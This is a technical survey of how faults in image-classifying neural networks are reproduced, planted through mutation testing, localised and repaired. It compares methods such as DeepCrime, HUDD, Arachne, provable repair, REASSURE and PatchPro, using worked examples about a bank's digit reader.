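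Jahangirova and colleagues dropped the two data conditions for SFData because realistic training data hardly matter for a tensor-shape fault. This raised SFData's eligible faults from 1 to 44 and the total from 47 to 90. They tried to reproduce faults by running each faulty and corrected program 20 times. A fault whose symptom was poor performance counted as reproduced only if the corrected program's worst run did at least as well as the faulty program's best run and the improvement was statistically significant.

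They reproduced 49 of the 90 faults (54%), and 46 of those behaved the same way in every run. Outdated software prevented 19 reproductions. In other cases, the supposed fix made no significant difference or worsened performance. Of the 49 reproduced faults, 29 came from SFData and only 20 from the other benchmarks. Tensor-shape faults are of little use for judging a test suite, because the program usually crashes no matter which images the suite contains.

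The match is poor partly because 84% of the 305 faults came from Stack Overflow, where posts often omit part of the code or the data. Developers usually publish a model on GitHub only after it works, so their earlier mistakes don't appear there. The four conditions are strict, and a fault that fails one may still resemble a common mistake. But Jahangirova and colleagues note that when researchers invent the missing code or data, the result is not very different from a fault planted by hand.

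### How to plant a fault

Mutation testing plants faults openly. *DeepMutation* (2018), an early version for neural networks, altered training data, training programs and finished networks, and left open how closely its mutants resembled human mistakes. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, started from human mistakes. They derived 35 kinds of change from three studies of real faults and built 24 of them into a tool, also called DeepCrime. It works in three steps:

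1. Plant an error that a developer might make, such as mislabelling some of the training data or lowering the learning rate.
2. Train the original and the altered version 20 times each. Training starts from random weights, so even a correct program produces a slightly different network every time.
3. Run the test suite on all 40 networks. The suite "kills" the mutant if the two groups' accuracies differ significantly (p < 0.05) and by at least half a standard deviation.

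Suppose the 20 correct digit readers have an average accuracy of 97.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the mutants average 97.7% with the same standard deviation, the gap is one standard deviation and the suite kills the mutant. A mutant that misreads five more crossed sevens in 5,000 images would average 97.8%, which is not a statistically significant difference with 20 runs. A fault that affects only a few unusual inputs can therefore survive even if the suite contains those inputs.

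A suite's mutation score for one kind of error is

mutation score = (settings killed by both the test suite and the training set) / (settings killed by the training set).

Humbatova and colleagues use the training set as the standard because a network is most sensitive to the data it learned from. In their example, the error is deleting part of the training data. The training set kills every mutant with 5% to 99% of the data deleted, while the test suite kills only those with 25% to 99% deleted. The score is the ratio of the two ranges, 0.74/0.94, or 0.79. The overall score is the average across all kinds of error. They call a mutant trivial if, on average, at least 90% of the training inputs expose it, since such a mutant doesn't help distinguish a good suite from a bad one.

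### What can planted faults replace?

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared mutants with 86 real faults. They trained each version five times and recorded how often each test input exposed it, meaning that the correct network got the input right and the faulty one got it wrong. If m is this share for the mutant and f the share for the real fault, then

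coupling = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m,

similarity = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f),

where each sum runs over all the test inputs. Suppose three inputs expose a mutant in 80%, 40% and 0% of runs, and the real fault in 40%, 40% and 80%. The coupling is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, so inputs that expose the mutant are fairly good at exposing the fault. The similarity is only 0.8/2.0, or 0.4, because the third input exposes the fault but never the mutant.

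Most kinds of DeepCrime mutant had a median coupling above 0.5, but the highest median similarity for any kind was only about 0.25. A suite that kills such mutants has a reasonable chance of exposing real faults, but the mutants and the faults mostly cause mistakes on different inputs. Ahmed and colleagues also tested DeepMutation++, a tool that alters a network after training, for example by shuffling weights or blocking neurons. Its mutants were less realistic overall. DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median similarity for 64 of the 86 faults, including ties. However, DeepCrime is slower because every mutant requires retraining. Earlier studies found that altering trained networks was about 60 to 150 times faster.

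Both tools were worse at imitating data faults such as missing values, duplicates and outliers. Similarity stayed below 0.4 for these faults, and no mutant came close to matching the real fault. This is a major gap for anyone mainly concerned with training data quality.

The comparison also depends on whether the 86 faults treated as real are mistakes that developers made. Sixty-seven of them came from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and Defects4ML. Jahangirova and colleagues found that only 42 of 142 eligible faults in these benchmarks met all four conditions. Ahmed and colleagues set a lower standard, requiring each fault to run and to change the network's behaviour. If benchmark creators invented parts of these faults, the mutants may match the creators' changes better than they match developers' mistakes.

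Planted faults, or mutants, can replace real ones when researchers need many faults with known causes, such as when comparing the sensitivity of two test suites. A small difference in the number of mutants killed, such as 46 against 44 in Kim and colleagues' experiment, isn't enough to choose between suites. Mutants can't show how often a fault occurs in practice or how much harm it does. They also leave out many faults. DeepCrime makes one change at a time, while 38% of the faults that Jahangirova and colleagues examined involved several. Even when applied repeatedly, DeepCrime's operators could fully recreate only 62 of the 305 faults. Excluding SFData and a benchmark written for a framework that DeepCrime doesn't support, they could fully recreate 61 of 142, or 43%.

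### Real and planted faults side by side

In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested four tools that try to identify what is wrong with a faulty network, using 13 planted faults from DeepCrime and 9 real ones. They measured recall, the share of the true causes that a tool named. At first they treated only the benchmark's own fix as correct.

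But a faulty network can have many good fixes, so the researchers searched for others by changing one setting at a time, training each new version ten times and keeping promising ones for further changes. Within 48 hours per fault, they found an average of 69 alternative fixes per planted fault and 28 per real one, all at least as good as the official fix. They then scored each tool by its best recall against any accepted fix.

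| Tool | Planted, official fix | Real, official fix | Planted, any fix | Real, any fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

If the evaluation had used only planted faults and official fixes, three tools would have tied for first place. On real faults, DeepFD was far ahead and the others found almost nothing. The real faults were harder partly because they had 2.7 causes on average, while each planted fault had one. DeepFD had an advantage because all nine real faults came from the benchmark its developers used to evaluate it, and they had chosen the fault types it should recognise with that benchmark in mind.

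Accepting alternative fixes is fairer, but it also makes chance matches more likely. DeepFD can report only five types of fault and often reported three or four at once, so with dozens of acceptable answers it had a good chance of matching one. It also doesn't identify which layer has the wrong activation function. When the researchers left out the two cases where this mattered, its overall recall with official fixes fell from 0.31 to 0.21, about the same as Neuralint and UMLAUT. Comparing DeepFD with random selections of the same number of fault types would show how much of its lead is due to chance.

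Planted faults, or mutants, can be harder to repair than real ones. Jahangirova and colleagues point out that in Kim and colleagues' study of program repair, the tools did better on real faults than on mutants. They attribute this to the mutants coming from more complex models trained on larger datasets, while many of the real faults came from small examples posted on a forum. To measure the effect of realism, researchers would need to compare real faults and mutants in networks of similar size, trained on similar data.

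## How do repair methods work, and what do their guarantees cover?

Once the bank knows which digits its network misreads, it can train the network further on similar images, search for better values for a few weights, calculate the smallest change that corrects chosen inputs, or add a small extra network that acts near the mistakes. The last two methods can come with a proof, but it covers only the repair set, which is the inputs or regions chosen in advance.

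### Retraining on more of the same failures

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced HUDD, a tool that groups a network's failures and looks for new training images like them. It works in five steps:

1. HUDD collects the test images that the network gets wrong. If the network outputs a number, such as an angle, an error above a chosen limit counts as wrong.
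2. For each of these images it computes heatmaps, which score how much every neuron contributed to the output. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that traces the output back through the network layer by layer.
3. It measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps and merges similar images into clusters. As *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) explains, it settles on the number of clusters beyond which adding another hardly makes them tighter.
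4. Engineers inspect each cluster and judge how likely and how dangerous that kind of failure is.
5. HUDD searches a pool of unlabelled images for ones whose heatmaps lie close to a cluster. People label these, and developers retrain the network with them.

If the crossbar confuses the bank's network, its crossed sevens should have similar heatmaps and end up in one cluster. HUDD could then pick more crossed sevens from a million unlabelled cheques, including ones that the network misreads with high confidence, which an uncertainty score would miss. *HUDD* (2022) points out that a random selection would contain fewer useful images for the same labelling cost. But the tool cannot look for a kind of failure that the test set doesn't contain.

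The 2020 study checked the clusters on simulated images whose settings the researchers knew. Images in a cluster tended to share some of these settings, which suggests that the clusters reflect real causes. The method needs access to the network's internals, and *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) notes that companies often buy networks that don't allow this.

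Retraining a network does not guarantee that it will fix the known mistakes or avoid introducing new ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) note in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that retraining can also take days, and that the original training data may be private or lost. Fine-tuning, which continues training on only the new images, needs less computation but can make the network misclassify inputs it used to get right. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) corrected 50 misclassified digits in a network with 98.0% accuracy. Fine-tuning reduced the accuracy to 67.0%, while retraining with the original data included raised it to 98.7%.

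### Searching for new weights

Other methods change only the weights they identify as likely causes of the mistakes. Arachne, for example, adjusts the weights of selected neurons to remove particular mistakes, such as repeated confusion of one class with another. Suppose such a tool selects 20 of the digit reader's 11,910 weights. A candidate repair is then a list of 20 new values. The tool tries many lists and gives each a score, called its fitness, which might rise with each corrected mistake and fall with each new one. It then uses the best lists to choose what to try next. In particle swarm optimisation, a common choice for these searches, the tool moves each list partly towards that list's best values so far and partly towards the best values found in any list.

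Arachne's search may end with some mistakes uncorrected, and Dong and colleagues point out that the method does not guarantee a correct result. The search also becomes harder as the number of suspect weights grows, as Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepProv*, so choosing the right weights matters a great deal.

SHARPEN, a newer tool presented in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), focuses mainly on that choice. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to a wrong output and compares this with the neuron's contribution in a normal case. It ranks the layers by the average difference, then ranks the neurons within the most suspicious layers. A search that learns which values should change together then modifies the selected neurons. SHARPEN was tested on adversarial examples, unfairness and backdoors,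 which are hidden triggers that make a network give a label chosen by an attacker. Accuracy usually fell by less than 2%. For backdoor repair, however, the paper describes comparing the faulty network with a clean version, which the bank would not have.

DeepProv leaves the weights alone and changes or switches off individual neurons' outputs. Adjusting a single layer improved accuracy on adversarial examples by about 55% on average. This method has no proof either.

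### The smallest change that corrects an input

A network with two weights is enough to show how a calculated repair works and what else it changes. The output is

y = w₂ × max(0, w₁ × x),

and both weights are 1. At x = 2 the output is 2, but suppose it has to be at least 3. If only w₂ may change, it must rise by at least 0.5, so the smallest repair sets it to 1.5. The output at x = 1 then moves from 1 to 1.5, although nobody asked for that.

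Sotoudeh and Thakur evaluate repairs with three measures:

- **Efficacy** is the share of the repair set that the repaired network gets right.
- **Generalisation** is the accuracy gained on similar inputs outside the repair set.
- **Drawdown** is the accuracy lost on inputs unrelated to the repair set.

The repair set in the example contains only x = 2, so efficacy is 100%. The repair also raises the output at x = 2.1 from 2.1 to 3.15, so it generalises to that input if the output there must also be at least 3. At x = 1, the output rises by half. If it must stay below 1.2, the repair has caused a new mistake, which counts as drawdown. If the limit were 2 instead, drawdown would be zero. Drawdown measures lost accuracy, so it can miss large changes in behaviour.

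The effect of changing w₁ is harder to calculate. With w₂ still at 1, the output at x = 2 is 2w₁ when w₁ is positive and 0 when it is negative, because the neuron switches off. In a deeper network, changing one weight alters the inputs to later neurons and may switch any of them on or off, and each switch changes the formula for the output. A solver that accounts for all these combinations soon becomes too slow. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, used a general-purpose solver to search for weights that satisfy a property at every input in a region. Their method could handle networks with up to a few hundred parameters.

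Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the switching by using two copies of the weights. The first copy never changes and only decides which neurons are on. The second copy computes the output, and the repair changes one of its layers. If v₁ and v₂ are the second copy's weights, the example becomes

y = v₂ × v₁ × x if w₁ × x > 0, and y = 0 otherwise.

Because w₁ stays at 1, the neuron remains on at x = 2 whatever the value of v₁. Setting v₁ to −1 gives an output of −2, whereas the ordinary network would give 0. The output is linear in v₁ as long as v₂ stays fixed. If both could change, the formula would contain a product of two unknowns, so the method repairs one layer at a time.

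The same holds for any layer of a larger network:

new output at x = old output at x + J × Δ.

Here Δ lists the changes to the layer's weights, and J gives the effect of each change on the output at x. Every requirement becomes a linear inequality, such as 2 + 2Δ ≥ 3 for the change to v₂ in the example. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them all is then a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. "Smallest" can refer to the total change or to the largest change to any single weight. If the inequalities contradict each other, the solver proves that no change to this layer of the two-copy network will work. This would happen in the example if the output at x = 1 also had to stay at exactly 1, since that requires Δ = 0.

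Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, limited here to nine classes. The network classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly but only 18.6% of 752 difficult ones. Repairing any one of seven layers made it classify all 752 correctly. The method proved that no repair existed for two other layers, and it ran out of time on one. Drawdown was 5.3 percentage points with the best layer, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 for two versions of fine-tuning. The 5.3 figure is biased somewhat low because the researchers chose the layer by its drawdown on the same photographs. They did not measure generalisation because the difficult photographs shared no feature to generalise from.

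Fu and Li object that a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. The two-weight example supports their objection, since the smallest possible repair raises the output by half at every positive x.

### From single inputs to whole regions

The method can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces, and within each piece the same neurons are on and the output is a linear function of the input. Suppose a network has one input, a neuron switches at x = 1, and the output must stay between two limits for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The pieces run from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5. A straight line stays within the limits if both of its ends do, so checking 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough. With more inputs, the pieces become polygons or higher-dimensional solids, and checking their corners is enough. The repair doesn't move the pieces,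 because the first copy of the weights still determines which neurons are on. So the corners can go into the linear program as ordinary repair inputs.

The point x = 1 needs two checks, one with each piece's formula, because the formulas may give different outputs there after the repair. If they do, the output jumps as x passes 1, which never happens in an ordinary ReLU network.

The number of corners limits the method to regions with few dimensions. A box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, corners even before the network divides it into pieces. The number of pieces grows roughly as mⁿ for m neurons and an n-dimensional region. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and five inputs, so that is about 90,000 pieces for a two-dimensional region and 2.4 trillion for a five-dimensional one. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the pieces only for lines and two-dimensional slices.

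They used lines to repair a digit network with 88,010 parameters that was 96.5% accurate on clean digits and 19.5% accurate on foggy ones. Each line ran from a clean digit to its foggy version, so it contained every intermediate amount of fog. For 100 lines, the linear program had to handle 16,024 points:

| Method | Generalisation to other foggy digits | Drawdown on clean digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
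| Provable repair, second layer | 42.9 points | 2.4 points | 11 minutes |
| Provable repair, last layer | 46.0 points | 5.9 points | 18 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 37.7 points | 31.4 points | 3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 60.0 points | 3.2 points | 2 seconds |

Fine-tuning with the better learning rate generalised much further than either provable repair and had nearly the lowest drawdown, but the worse learning rate ruined the network. Provable repair has no learning rate to set, and it guarantees the right label at every point on all 100 lines, whereas fine-tuning used only a sample of those points. Still, a developer who mainly wants the network to read new foggy digits would do better to fine-tune it, trying a few learning rates.

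For ACAS Xu, the researchers repaired ten slices on which a network broke one of its safety rules. The repair took 21 seconds and caused no new mistakes on 5,466 inputs that the network had previously handled correctly. It also removed 5,176 of the 5,466 violations tested outside the repair set. The other 290 remained because the "provable" guarantee covers only the ten slices.

### Adding a patch

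Changing the two weights cannot raise the output at x = 2 to 3 while keeping the output at x = 1 at 1, because the output at x = 2 is always twice the output at x = 1. An extra neuron could do both by adding max(0, x − 1) to the output. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, adds neurons systematically and keeps the original weights.

Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must never exceed 2:

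y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

At (0.9, 0.9) the output is 2.6. REASSURE, whose creators use a similar example, would repair it as follows:

1. Find the linear piece that contains the bad input. Here both neurons are on, so the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 throughout the piece.
2. Use a linear program to find a correction p that brings the whole piece within the limit with the smallest maximum change. One solution is p = −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7.
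3. Build a support network s that equals 1 inside the piece and drops steeply to 0 outside it.
4. Add ReLU(p + Ks − K) − ReLU(−p + Ks − K) to the output, where K is at least as large as p ever gets in either direction.

Inside the piece, s = 1, so the added term equals p. Where s = 0, both ReLUs receive zero or less, so the term is zero. At (0.2, 0.1), for example, the first neuron is off and the output stays at 0.3. The repair also changes outputs inside the piece that were already correct. At (1, 0), it lowers the output from an acceptable 2 to 1.5.

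Fu and Li proved that REASSURE can repair any bad input along with the rest of its piece. If s drops steeply enough, pieces that don't touch the repaired one stay exactly as they were, and neighbouring pieces that satisfied the property still do. They compared it with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method on a small collision-avoidance network with three inputs, in which 87 pieces broke a rule. Both methods repaired all 87, but accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8% with REASSURE and to 85.6% with the other method. REASSURE's patches average 66 new parameters per piece, so 87 pieces need about 5,700, while the original network had around 3,000.

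Keeping changes local also limits generalisation. Fu and Li repaired a network on digits from the MNIST test set and then measured its accuracy on the same set. Correcting 100 of the 10,000 digits raised accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%, the gain expected from those 100 alone, so the patches apparently corrected hardly any others. Chi, Ma and colleagues (*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, 2024) used REASSURE to repair networks on adversarial digits, then tested them on other adversarial versions of the same digits, all within a radius of 0.1. The repaired networks got between 1.4% and 14.7% of these right, so a single linear piece must be much smaller than the box around an image.

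For large networks, REASSURE can attach its patch to a late layer to make the calculation manageable. The patch then affects only inputs whose values at that layer are close to those of the repaired input, but these may include images that look different to a person. When Fu and Li used this approach to correct errors on 50 photographs in a modified AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

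### Bounds instead of corners

Newer methods use a verifier instead of counting corners. The verifier calculates limits that the outputs cannot exceed anywhere in a region. These limits may be wider than the actual range of outputs, but if every output within them satisfies the property, the whole region does.

A 2020 method by Dong and colleagues splits a region of inputs in half if the verifier cannot prove the property for it, then tries again. Where splitting no longer helps, the method finds an input that breaks the property, adjusts the neurons most responsible, and runs the verifier again. A gate then sends each input to the version of the network repaired for its region. Across 587 repair tasks on collision-avoidance networks and image classifiers, the method succeeded about 95% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. The repaired networks agreed with the originals on 97.5%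 of inputs.

Chi and colleagues' tool, PatchPro, trains a separate patch for the box around each repair image. The verifier calculates how far any wrong label's score could rise above the right one's anywhere in the box, and training reduces that amount. A value of zero proves that the patched network labels every input in the box correctly. On three networks that classify digits, PatchPro proved this for up to 1,000 boxes at radii of up to 0.3, in 12 to 21 minutes, with no drawdown. It also repaired 35 ACAS Xu networks for one safety rule, each with a patch as large as the original network.

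These are proofs over all 784 dimensions, which corner-based methods cannot provide. But PatchPro first checks whether an input lies in one of the boxes and then applies that box's patch. A program that stored the 1,000 images and returned the stored label for any input inside their boxes would give the same guarantee, so the patches are useful only if they also help outside the boxes.

Outside the boxes, PatchPro applies the patches for the label the original network gives. With this rule, the digit networks withstood a strong attack on 91% to 98% of test images. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy was 93.4% both on ordinary photographs and under attack, at both radii tested. These results may not hold in real use, because PatchPro chooses the patches from the network's label for the original image and keeps them for every altered version. A deployed system would receive only the altered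 image, so it would first have to detect the attack and work out the original label.

PatchPro has no proofs for the larger networks, which include a ResNet152 (a 152-layer classifier). For these networks, it repairs a late layer and estimates the range of that layer's values from a sample of attacks, so other attacks could produce values outside the range the repair covers.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extends guarantees to fairness. Its tool, ProF, takes 100 people from a dataset, along with every variant of each person that differs in gender, race or age. The repaired network must give all variants of a person the same decision. ProF first trains the earlier layers so that the variants produce similar values, then calculates the smallest change to the last layer that makes the decisions provably equal.

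The width of the verifier's limits matters here. In one of their examples, x₁ lies between 0 and 8, x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and

y = 1 − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂).

Each ReLU can reach 14, but one does so only when x₂ is 1 and the other only when x₂ is −1. The true lowest output is −0.6. Treating the ReLUs separately gives −1.8, and a repair based on that figure would change the last layer more than necessary. ProF therefore tracks how the neurons depend on the same inputs, which gives tighter limits and, in the paper's tests, higher accuracy after repair.

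Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. Before repair, an average of 9 of the 100 chosen people could get a different decision if only a protected attribute changed. After repair, none could, and this result is proved. Across the full datasets, the share fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, compared with 3.02% for the best earlier method. On 100,000 random inputs, it fell from 4.79% to 0.33%. These last two reductions were measured but not proved. Repairs took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points.

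After repair for either gender or age, the network's accuracy on the credit dataset fell from 72.67% to 69.67%, and the tests found no unfair decisions. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good credit risks, so approving everyone would satisfy the fairness property with roughly 70% accuracy. The results are therefore consistent with a network that approves everyone, but they don't prove that the repaired network does so.

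## What do repairs fix and what do they break?

You et al. ran the largest comparison of how repair methods affect a network's behavior on inputs outside the repair set. They found 36 model repair methods, excluded one because it was old and 19 because they could not obtain, reproduce or adapt them, and tested the other 16 on five image datasets.

### Why earlier results were hard to compare

Developers of repair methods had mostly chosen their own tests. Apricot's developers used only CIFAR-10, GenMuNN's used only MNIST, and DISTRREP's used only a driving dataset that few others use. Most papers reported one or two measures of correctness and ignored the effects on robustness, fairness and answers that were correct before the repair.

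Some studies also had data leakage, because researchers used test images for the repair itself or to choose the best of several repaired versions. Suppose a method runs 20 times from different random starts, and each run corrects about 20 of 5,000 test images and breaks about 20 others. The number corrected minus the number broken varies by about six images from run to run, so the best run will probably look about 12 images better than the original, even though no run has improved the network. That apparent gain of 0.24 percentage points would disappear on new images.

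You and colleagues split the data the same way for every method. For digits, they used 54,000 images for training, 6,000 for choosing between repaired versions, 5,000 for repair and 5,000 for the final test. They also reproduced each method's published results before trying it on new datasets.

### Counting repairs and breaks

The comparison sets the negative flip rate, the share of all test inputs that a repair newly breaks, against the repair rate:

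repair rate = (mispredicted test inputs that the repaired network gets right) / (test inputs that the old network mispredicted).

The bank's digit reader mispredicts 105 of 5,000 images. A repair rate of 20% corrects 21 of them, and a negative flip rate of 0.4% breaks 20 others. The network now makes 104 errors, and its accuracy has risen from 97.90% to 97.92%. One rate is 50 times the other, yet they almost cancel, because

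change in accuracy = repair rate × old error rate − negative flip rate.

The paper's printed formula for the repair rate divides by all test inputs, but the reported rates must be shares of the mispredicted inputs. One network mispredicted only 2.10% of its inputs, yet its reported repair rate is 73.97%.

Other studies report a break rate, the share of inputs the old network got right that the repaired network gets wrong. *NeuRecover* (2022), which introduced a search-based repair tool, warns that the harm from breaking 1% of the inputs the old network got right usually far outweighs the benefit of repairing 1% of those it got wrong.

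### What the sixteen methods achieved

Whole-model methods retrain or fine-tune the entire network, while the others change selected layers or neurons. The last column gives the relative change, so a fall from 80% to 79.2% accuracy would count as −1%.

| Kind of method | Number tested | Repair rate | Negative flip rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model | 6 | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
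| Neuron-level | 8 | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |
| Layer-level | 2 | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |

The order of the repair rates is more certain than the gaps between them. A plain average of the individual results gives 19.5%, 7.2% and 4.9%, and the layer-level figure comes from only six results. The averages also make the whole-model methods look better than they are, because You et al. excluded all five cases in which a method reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and all five involved whole-model methods.

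Converting some of the rates into images shows how differently the methods behave:

| Method and dataset | Mispredicted before | Corrected | Newly broken | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot, MNIST | 105 | 78 | 20 | 13 h 46 min |
| I-REPAIR, CIFAR-10 | 689 | 135 | 368 | 36 min |
| Editable Training, CIFAR10S | 3,446 | 1,257 | 1,240 | 323 h |
| Arachne, ImageNet | 7,075 | 24 | 28 | 7 h 41 min |

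Apricot worked well on digits, cutting the number of errors from 105 to 47. Editable Training corrected 36.49% of the mispredictions on CIFAR10S, a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and grey photographs. But it also introduced new mispredictions on 12.39% of all the images, so the number of errors barely changed after nearly two weeks of computing. I-REPAIR, which adjusts selected weights, introduced nearly three mispredictions for each one it corrected.

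Methods corrected more than 5% of the mispredictions without losing accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases, ten of which involved whole-model methods. HUDD, which selects new training images similar to the failures, raised accuracy on CIFAR10S by about 5%, but it also turned correct predictions into wrong ones on 6.59% of the images. Only three methods never lowered accuracy. One was FSGMix, which fine-tunes on mildly altered training images. Of the other two, GenMuNN corrected nothing on four of the five datasets, and VeRe worked on only one dataset, where it corrected 0.53% of the mispredictions.

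The methods that changed the network most generally corrected more mistakes and broke more correct answers. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), by NeuRecover's developers, notes that existing studies had reduced such breaks but had not reported a repair that caused none. (One number in the comparison is plainly wrong. HybridRepair cannot have broken 34.27% of the CIFAR10S images, because it corrected only 6.78% of the mispredictions and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.)

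Repairs worked less well on larger networks. Apricot's repair rate fell from 73.97% on the 8-layer digit network to 2.62% on a 69-layer network for CIFAR10S. On a 249-layer network for ImageNet, it reduced accuracy by more than 10%, which counted as a failure. You et al. conclude that current methods suit small networks better. Size may not be the only reason, because the images, the number of classes and the original accuracy also differed between networks. Researchers would have to repair small and large networks trained on the same data to isolate the effect of size.

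### Robustness and fairness

A repair can also change how a network responds to attacks. You and colleagues measured how often a small deliberate change to an image made the network wrong. On digits, Apricot and Editable Training reduced the attack's success rate by 70% and 80%, although neither aims at robustness. HUDD made every network at least slightly easier to attack. Apricot helped on CIFAR-10 as well, but made the face classifier about 7% easier to attack. (The printed formula for this measure also seems to have the wrong denominator. It divides by all test images and counts only those classified correctly, yet it supposedly gave about 80% for a network that is 65.54% accurate.)

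A repair can do damage without changing the average success rate. If it protects 50 images that were vulnerable but makes 50 others vulnerable, the rate stays the same. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls the newly vulnerable images robustness negative flips. The 16-method comparison did not count them.

The comparison measured fairness by the gap between two groups in the network's confidence in the favourable label, averaged over cases where that label was right and cases where it was wrong. The face images were grouped by race, and the CIFAR10S photographs by whether they were in colour or grey. On faces, the layer-level method 3M-DNN increased the gap by 44%, from 0.0202 to 0.0291 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the neuron-level method INNER reduced it by 34%, to 0.0134. These percentages are large because the initial gap was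 small. The gap on CIFAR10S started much larger, at 0.3188, and INNER again did best, reducing it to 0.2926.

INNER would still be a poor choice for many purposes. It broke 9.60% of the CIFAR10S images, and after it repaired the digit network, the attack succeeded 99.70% of the time. No method did well on every measure, so a developer has to decide which kind of damage is acceptable before choosing a method.

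### Methods that could not be applied

Of the 80 combinations of sixteen methods and five datasets, 17 gave no usable repair. Accuracy collapsed in five, two failed during the run, and ten were incompatible from the start. REASSURE, for example, needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. NeuRecover compares the network with versions saved during training, which the researchers did not have for the ImageNet network. 3M-DNN ran out of memory on that network. A company that buys a finished network could easily lack the layers REASSURE needs or the saved versions NeuRecover needs.

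Some methods were also too slow to use in practice. 3M-DNN took less than a minute on each of the four datasets where it worked. HUDD took about a minute for digits and 12 hours for ImageNet. Apricot trains 20 additional networks to decide how to adjust the weights, which took 227 hours on CIFAR-10.

### Combining the old and new networks

If a repaired network misclassifies images that the old network classified correctly, developers can keep the old network and combine the two. You et al. tried five ways of doing this. Soft voting averages the two networks' probabilities for each label. Hard voting takes the most common label and settles ties by confidence, so when two networks disagree, the more confident network's label is used. The other three methods adjust for how uncertain each network is. One estimates this by adding noise to the input, another by randomly switching off neurons,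 and the third uses labelled data to correct the networks' confidence.

They tested these combinations on five repaired networks and gave detailed results for one, a face classifier repaired with Apricot. Unfairness, negative flips and the attack's success rate all fell, while accuracy stayed fairly high. They say the trends for the other four were similar. They acknowledge that voting reduces these problems without removing their cause. The bank would also have to run two networks on every cheque.

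Voting can also undo the repair, especially when the old network is confident in its mistake. Suppose the old network gives a crossed seven a 0.99 probability of being a 4, and the repaired one gives 0.70 to 7 and 0.30 to 4. Soft voting averages the two networks' probabilities, which gives 4 a score of 0.645, so the crossed seven is misclassified again.

Researchers who study ordinary model updates have tried other remedies. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers. *FlipGuard* (2024) describes several later ways to reduce it, such as training the new network to imitate the old one or learning how to mix their predictions. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) blends the weights of the old and new networks, so only one network has to run.

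Combining repairs is another possibility. You and colleagues found that HybridRepair and Apricot corrected largely different images. *AIREPAIR* (2022), an earlier comparison of three methods on the same networks, also found that the methods complemented each other. Neither study showed that a combined repair keeps each method's corrections without also keeping its new mistakes.

### Would ordinary fine-tuning do as well?

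None of the 16 methods is plain fine-tuning on the repair set. Several fine-tune on images that they select or alter, but without a plain fine-tuning baseline, we can't tell whether selecting or altering the images helped. The study's other limits make close rankings doubtful. You and colleagues tested only image classifiers, mostly with each method's default settings, and ran each method three times per dataset. INNER's repair rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 8.85% with a standard deviation of 6.26 points, so another three runs could easily change its rank. Default settings can be misleading because the learning rate alone determined whether fine-tuning on foggy digits ruined the network.

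In other studies that did compare repair tools with ordinary training, training usually corrected more mistakes, but the narrower tools often broke fewer correct answers. *Arachne* (2019) targeted a classifier's most frequent confusion on CIFAR-10, which was labelling cats as dogs. Retraining corrected the classifier's answers on 549 test images and broke correct answers on 452. Arachne corrected 106, mostly cats, and broke 98, about half of them dogs, because it mainly made the network more likely to answer "cat". It broke far fewer answers than retraining overall, but slightly more for each one it corrected. Its developers call their version of retraining too simplistic, so a better version might have increased retraining's advantage.

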